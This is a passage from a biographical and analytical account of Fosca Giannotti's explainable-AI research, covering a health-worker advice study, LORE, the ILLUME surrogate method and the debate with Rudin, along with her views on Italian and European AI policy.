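In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), Panigutti, Beretta, Giannotti and Pedreschi tested Doctor XAI's explanations on health workers. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

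The researchers recruited 31 participants online and analysed the answers of 28, of whom 20 were nurses and five were doctors. Each participant read a patient's history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, then saw an AI system's prediction and made a second estimate. Everyone did this for two patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted the past conditions that had influenced the prediction and showed missing conditions that would have changed it.

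The main measure was the "weight of advice", |F − I| / |A − I|, where I is the first estimate, F is the final estimate and A is the system's advice. The advice was always 100 per cent, because the researchers chose only patients for whom the system had correctly predicted a heart attack. Somebody who moved from 40 to 70 per cent would score 30/60, or 0.5.

The median was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). At least half the participants therefore ignored the prediction when it came without an explanation. But the explanations did not significantly change how confident participants felt, how much they said they trusted the system, or whether they intended to use it. Many found the explanation unsatisfactory, and one doctor said it made the decision slower and harder.

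So the participants followed an explanation that they didn't particularly like. Panigutti and colleagues suggest that this could be automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. The study cannot settle this because the advice was always right, so following it always helped. A useful explanation should also help people reject bad advice, which the study could not test. CORDIS reports more than 200 health professionals for this line of work, a figure that probably combines several studies.

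### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known objection to methods like LORE in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a surrogate that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Any other surrogate is wrong about some cases, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

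A surrogate may reproduce a model's decisions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a bank's model rejects people from certain postcodes, where incomes are low. A surrogate could reproduce most of these decisions with a rule about income. An applicant from one of these postcodes who then earned more and applied again would still be rejected. Rudin also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, the kind of data LORE handles.

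I think LORE's 59 per cent score for counterfactuals supports her first point.

The group made its case for post-hoc methods in June 2018, before Rudin's paper. Pedreschi and colleagues distinguish between developers, who control how they build a model, and outsiders, who face a black box somebody else built. A defendant with a COMPAS score cannot replace COMPAS, which is a trade secret, with a simpler model, and may get no explanation without a post-hoc method.

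This is a good answer for outsiders if they can query the system. LORE needs thousands of queries, which a company with a secret scoring system may well refuse. LORE would also have missed the cause in Giannotti's bank story unless someone knew that the former owner's record was among the inputs. The answer is less useful to a bank or hospital that builds its own model and could choose an interpretable one. Pedreschi and colleagues proposed that developers, too, could train a black box and then explain it, which is the practice Rudin opposes.

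The group has worked on both approaches. In 2022 Scuola Normale Superiore's *Announcement of Public Selection for 1 Research Grant* advertised a post within the XAI project for research on models that are "transparent by design". The project also published Geolet (2023), an interpretable model for classifying trajectories, by Monreale, Nanni and three others.

### ILLUME

By 2025 Giannotti and her co-authors were themselves criticising local surrogates. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) lists instability, sensitivity to settings, slowness and misleading results among the faults of existing local methods, and traces them mainly to the invented neighbours. The paper's alternative, ILLUME, trains one simple surrogate for all cases and adapts it to each one, without inventing neighbours.

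For each case, a neural network produces a set of weights W, which combine the m original features x into k new quantities z. A simple model with fixed weights β, the same for everyone, then predicts the black box's output from these quantities. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives the importance ψ of each original feature:

```
z_r   = W_1r·x_1 + ... + W_mr·x_m
score = β_1·z_1 + ... + β_k·z_k
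ψ_j   = β_1·W_j1 + ... + β_k·W_jk
```

In the paper's example, a bank rejects Alice, who is 25 and has a low income and a high level of education. Suppose there are two new quantities, with β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1. If Alice's income has a weight of 0.4 in the first quantity and none in the second, its importance is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If her education has a weight of 0.5 in the second only, its importance is 0.5. If her age has weights of 0.1 and −0.4, its importance is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so income matters most. Another applicant would have different weights (W) but the same β. The training penalises sharp changes in W between similar applicants, so that they get similar explanations.

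ILLUME can also produce rules if the shared model is a decision tree. When the surrogate gives a different decision from the black box, ILLUME uses the explanation of the nearest case that received the same decision and on which the two agree. This guarantees an explanation that fits the decision, but the explanation is of a different case.

On 18 real datasets, ILLUME's rules scored clearly higher than LORE's for robustness, or how little they change between similar cases (0.505 against 0.225), and for faithfulness to the black box (0.658 against 0.500). For feature importance, ILLUME was slightly less robust than LIME and slightly less faithful than SHAP, another popular method. It was also far faster. After a few seconds of training, it explained a case with 16 features in about 0.005 seconds, while LIME needed about 8 seconds for a case with 8.

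Piaggesi and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were true, using artificial black boxes whose real reasons they knew. A score of 1 means that the stated importances are exactly proportional to the real ones. With four features, ILLUME scored 0.588, LIME 0.420 and SHAP 0.303. With 64 features, 48 of them irrelevant, the scores fell to 0.077, 0.054 and 0.030. ILLUME scored highest in both cases, but with 64 features none of the three came close to the real reasons. The group's own experiments therefore provide direct evidence for Rudin's objection.

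In January 2026 the European Research Council (ERC) listed ILLUME-4-Science, Giannotti's next use of ILLUME, among its new Proof of Concept grants. The project is hosted by the Scuola Normale. These small grants are for turning the results of earlier ERC projects into something usable. Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia's *In Genoa, Milan and Naples, five IIT researchers win new ERC funding* reports 136 winners and about €150,000 for each of the institute's own five, so Giannotti's grant is probably of a similar size.

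The project will apply ILLUME to pharmacology and cancer research, where, according to CORDIS, an explanation is often more useful than a prediction because it can suggest a new hypothesis. It will also extend ILLUME to images, time series, and genetic and protein data, and add an interface that scientists can use without help. Genetic datasets often have thousands of features, so the researchers will need much better accuracy than ILLUME achieved with 64 features. The project opened with a meeting in Pisa on 21 May 2026. The programme, Scuola Normale Superiore's *(X)AI4Science ERC PoC XAI Project Kick-off* (2026), lists talks on ILLUME by Martino Ciaperoni, Margherita Lalli and Simone Piaggesi, followed by a panel with researchers from biology, chemistry, mathematics, physics and medicine.

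## The Scuola Normale chair, honours, public offices and positions on AI, 2019 to 2026

In November 2021 Giannotti left the CNR to become professor of computer science at the Scuola Normale. The school had never had a chair in the subject, according to Il Tirreno's *Prima cattedra in Informatica* (2021) and Permisi's interview in the Corriere della Sera.

This was a late start, as the University of Pisa had offered a computing degree since 1969. Giannotti told Permisi that the school's science faculty had only had chairs in the "pure sciences". By her account, that changed around 2019, when the school began the competition for the post and came to see computer science as important in its own right. She described the chair as another bridge between Pisa's institutions and planned to continue her existing research.

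The Scuola Normale Superiore lists four courses that Giannotti teaches: Explainable Artificial Intelligence, Introduction to Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence: a modern approach, and Responsible Generative AI. In April 2022 the school opened a competition for a three-year research post in AI, with her in charge of the research.

### Gender quotas

In the Corriere headline, Giannotti calls quotas "necessary". She doesn't use that word in the printed answers, but her position there is close to it. She argued that institutions tend to preserve themselves, so change needs rules that "force things a little" and imposed targets. She also pointed out that Italian rules did not allow universities to give women priority.

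Permisi had asked about three new graduates who accused the Scuola Normale of neglecting gender equality. Giannotti answered cautiously that she did not know the school well from the inside and that it was making an effort. She cited its director, Luigi Ambrosio, who had asked people to look at the trend rather than the current numbers. Those numbers were poor, and Giannotti expected to be the only woman among the full professors of science, though she hoped not to remain so.

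More broadly, she worried that women had gradually left computing since her student days. She thought this mattered more than it once did because people who work on AI and data science are "designing the society of the future".

### Honours

The honour her biographies mention most often is a place in KDnuggets' *19 Inspiring Women in AI, Big Data, Data Science, Machine Learning* (2019), a list for International Women's Day. KDnuggets had listed 18 women the year before, and readers had complained about omissions, so it chose 19 new names. The others include Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the online course company Coursera, and Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial analysis.

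KDnuggets mentions no jury or criteria. Its entry on Giannotti covers her laboratory, her work on movement data, social networks and privacy, and SoBigData, in much the same words as the laboratory's own biography of her. It doesn't mention explainable AI. The list is therefore a sign of her reputation in data mining, not an assessment of her work by other scientists.

Giannotti also won a Tecnovisionarie prize, in the AI and big data category, on 10 June 2021. An Italian association for women in technology awards the prize to women who show vision in their work, giving priority to social impact, transparency and ethics. According to Women&Tech's *International award The Technovisionaries® 2021* (2021), a jury chose 13 winners, one per category, from 70 candidates. Most of the jurors came from business, museums and the media, and the association did not single out any particular piece of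 Giannotti's research. Maria Chiara Carrozza, then president of the CNR, Giannotti's employer, presented the prize.

### Public offices and present roles

Giannotti has represented Italy in Cluster 4 (digital technology, industry and space) of Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme, since February 2020. The programme runs from 2021 to 2027, according to Confindustria's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 Cluster 4* (2025), so she must have started while it was still in preparation. CNR-IRET's *Carlo Calfapietra appointed as Italian expert in Horizon Europe's Cluster 6* describes a similar post, in which the research ministry appoints an expert who helps to coordinate research and represents Italy in strategic decisions.

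Giannotti was one of at least two Italian delegates for Cluster 4, although her biographies call her "the" delegate. Michela Milano, a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, held the same title in November 2023.

In July 2021 three Italian ministers appointed Giannotti to a group of nine academics who advised them on AI. PisaToday's *Due scienziati del Cnr di Pisa tra i consulenti del Governo* (2021) reports that the group had to update the national AI strategy and fit it to the plan for spending Italy's European recovery funds. The government adopted a new strategy that November.

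Those funds later paid for FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), a national partnership of universities and research institutes. Giannotti was a member of its scientific committee in November 2023.

Giannotti used to coordinate the research infrastructure SoBigData. PisaToday still called her its coordinator in July 2021, when it had 32 centres. Undated biographies from the Scuola Normale and the European Research Council describe her as deputy director of SoBigData++, a later stage of the project.

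The most recent biography is Social Europe's author page from autumn 2026. It mentions only her chair, her leadership of a Scuola Normale research group called DHAI, and her position as a research associate at ISTI. This is how her roles stood in late 2026:

| Role | Known dates | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, Scuola Normale | From November 2021 | Current |
| Leader of the DHAI group | Autumn 2026 | Current |
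| Research associate, ISTI | Autumn 2026 | Current |
| Co-leader, KDD Lab | From the mid-1990s | Probably current |
| Delegate, Horizon Europe Cluster 4 | From February 2020 | Probably current |
| Deputy director, SoBigData++ | After July 2021 | Uncertain |
| Scientific committee, FAIR | November 2023 | Uncertain |
| Expert group on the national AI strategy | From July 2021 | Past |

Nanni heads only ISTI-CNR's unit of the KDD Lab, so the European Research Council can still describe Giannotti as co-leader of the whole laboratory.

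### Italy's AI strategy

Giannotti has commented on AI policy since at least 2019. Only her interviews present her views alone, because she co-wrote her articles and signed two appeals without being named as an author of either.

In February 2021 she and Pedreschi wrote in the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that Italy had plenty of AI initiatives but no plan that connected them. *L'intelligenza artificiale in cerca di strategia* (Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2021) listed initiatives by separate ministries, including a national doctorate for more than 200 students and a proposed AI institute in Turin. By comparison, France had committed €1.5 billion over four years to a single plan and Germany €3 billion over six.

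They proposed funding research, training and practical innovation together. They warned that spending the recovery money only on infrastructure such as cloud computing and broadband would be an "unforgivable mistake", because companies and public offices would lack people who could use it. They also proposed building a network of research centres from the best existing groups across Italy and connecting it to similar networks abroad.

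The authors had a stake in the second proposal, since Pisa was one of the places likely to benefit. FAIR is a network of this type, and Pedreschi came to lead its section on human-centred AI. Their stake doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the article gives little reason to prefer it to one large institute, which could be easier to run and might attract more foreign researchers.

### The open letter on generative models

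On 26 November 2023 Giannotti signed the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter about the European Union's AI Act, which was then in the final stage of negotiation. The letter concerned foundation models, large models such as GPT-4 that other companies use to build their own products. The signatories asked the Italian government to keep working for a final text with clear rules for these models, but did not ask for a ban or a pause.

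Their main argument was economic. A small Italian firm might use an American model to build a program that sorts job applications. If the law covered only the finished program, the firm would have to show that it was reliable and transparent. But the firm would know little about the model's training data and could not correct the model's faults. Rules for the model's developer would give that duty to the company able to carry it out.

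The main counter-argument was that the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology. Germany, France and Italy had taken this position in a joint paper earlier that month. They worried about holding back European developers, and wanted model makers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Because Italy had backed this position, the signatories were being tactful when they asked it to "continue" its efforts.

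The signatories replied that experience had amply shown that voluntary codes were insufficient, but they gave no examples. The case of the small firm is a better reply, because a code without penalties does not help a firm get information that a developer would rather keep. The signatories did not estimate what binding rules would cost European developers, which was the governments' main worry. The final Act, adopted in June 2024, contains binding rules for general-purpose models.

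The letter has no named author. Giannotti comes first among the individual signatories, followed by Pedreschi and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The order isn't alphabetical, so she may have helped to organise the letter, but her signature proves only that she endorsed it. Nine organisations also signed, including FAIR and the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence.

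### "Irresponsible" releases

Giannotti put her own view more sharply in an interview with Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation. The interview is undated, but she mentions a White House order from October 2023 as recent. She called it "irresponsible" to put generative models such as ChatGPT on the market before the technology was robust. Nobody could explain why such a model produced a particular answer, she said, and the large companies had no interest in finding out. She added that someone could build a version specialising in Dante, but a reader who wanted to check its statements would never learn where they came from.

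The interviewer raised an objection from Guido Boella, a computer scientist at the University of Turin, who had argued that modern systems learn from so much complex data that nobody can trace their decisions any more. Giannotti answered that doctors, banks and courts mostly need predictive systems, which choose between known options, and that developers can train these on well-documented data. For example, if a system for checking skin spots was trained only on pale skin, a developer who knows the data can predict that it will make mistakes on dark skin.

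This is a good reason to document data, but it only partly answers Boella, because a neural network can be impossible to follow even when its developer knows every example in the training data. Giannotti largely agreed with Boella about generative models.

She also rejected the idea that nobody can stop technology, and gave seat belts and catalytic converters as examples of society having done so. But governments let people go on driving and only made manufacturers add this equipment, so the examples support the kind of regulation that the open letter requested. Giannotti went further at one point and said that Europe could keep a technology off its market if it was not reliable enough. She thought that the public might otherwise refuse to adopt generative AI, but so far its use has grown enormously.

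Giannotti said that in her project's trials with experts, explanations made it easier for people to change or confirm their opinion. She concluded that explainable AI helps preserve critical thinking. The 2022 test with health workers does not support that conclusion, because the system's advice was always correct.

### Explanation in the AI Act

By 2025 the question was how to apply the finished law. Giannotti discussed it with Pedreschi and three younger researchers in a law journal. Tramacere, Di Vece and colleagues (2025), in *AI Act, trasparenza ed explainable AI*, argue that developers of high-risk systems will need explainable AI to meet the Act's requirements. Three articles of the Act matter most here:

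- Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the results.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people supervise the system, ignore its output and stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the system.

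Tramacere and colleagues consider Article 86 a limited remedy because it covers only some high-risk systems, leaves out medical ones, and applies only after the decision. It also depends on the other two articles. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a provider that never documented its choices, the bank will have little to tell a rejected customer. Tramacere and colleagues therefore want providers to build in explanations before a system reaches the market.

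They also distinguish explanation from justification. A bank might accurately explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's ethnic origin, but the refusal would still be illegal. To judge whether a decision is lawful, a court also needs to know what the system was for and how its developers built it.

The article calls existing explanation techniques and design methods a solid starting point for predictive systems, which is more optimistic than some of Giannotti's own results support. In the same year, she and her co-authors on ILLUME showed how far explanations can be from the real reasons for a model's output.

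Tramacere and colleagues are much more cautious about generative AI. They write that present techniques do not transfer to it and that researchers still disagree about what an explanation of a generated text should be. They also warn against relying on chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, because it can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached that answer.

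### The call for international red lines

Giannotti's second appeal was a global call for governments to reach a binding international agreement on limits to AI by the end of 2026. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched it at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Russell, who heads the Berkeley centre, and Nicolas Miailhe, then president of The Future Society, had both signed the Italian letter in 2023.

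The University of Pisa's *United Nations, global appeal for limits on AI* (2025) reports that the appeal gathered more than 300 signatures within three weeks, including those of ten Nobel laureates. It lists five Italians: Giannotti, Pedreschi, Carrozza, the physicist Giorgio Parisi and the former prime minister Enrico Letta. The university describes Pedreschi as one of the promoters, but Giannotti only as a signatory.

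The main objection to such an agreement is that it would be hard to enforce. The largest models need enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide, but anyone who has a finished model can easily copy it and use it in secret. Countries that kept to the limits might then fall behind those that cheated. Nearly every country has joined the ban on biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

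The United States also objects on principle. Two days after the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected international control of AI.

### The encyclical and platform work

In 2026 Giannotti gave an interview about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In *Cosa ci dice sull'IA l'enciclica "Magnifica Humanitas"*, Carra lists the topics as the risks of large language models, regulation, education and an "ecology of knowledge" that would lead to more sustainable and varied kinds of AI. Carra's written introduction does not separate the Pope's points from Giannotti's, though Giannotti had discussed the first three topics before. It also dates the presentation of the encyclical to 15 May, which is probably the day the Pope signed it. *Discorso di apertura* (Parolin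 2026), the cardinal's opening speech at the presentation, is dated 25 May.

That October she turned to labour policy in *Platform Work in Italy Has Become a Trap for the Vulnerable* (Cirillo, Guarascio and colleagues, 2026), written with two economists and two researchers in her own field. The team used machine learning and explainable AI to analyse a representative national survey of people who find work through apps and websites, such as food couriers. They sorted these workers into four groups by employment status and how much they depended on the income. The most precarious group grew from 2 per cent of the total in 2018 to 54 per cent in 2021, and two-thirds of platform workers postponed medical treatment in 2021.

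The paper calls on the government to monitor platform work regularly, improve social protection for people without standard jobs, and restore stable employment. Its figures best support the call for regular monitoring. They end in 2021, during the pandemic, which its authors believe pushed many unemployed people into this work. Newer data would show how many of them have since left it.
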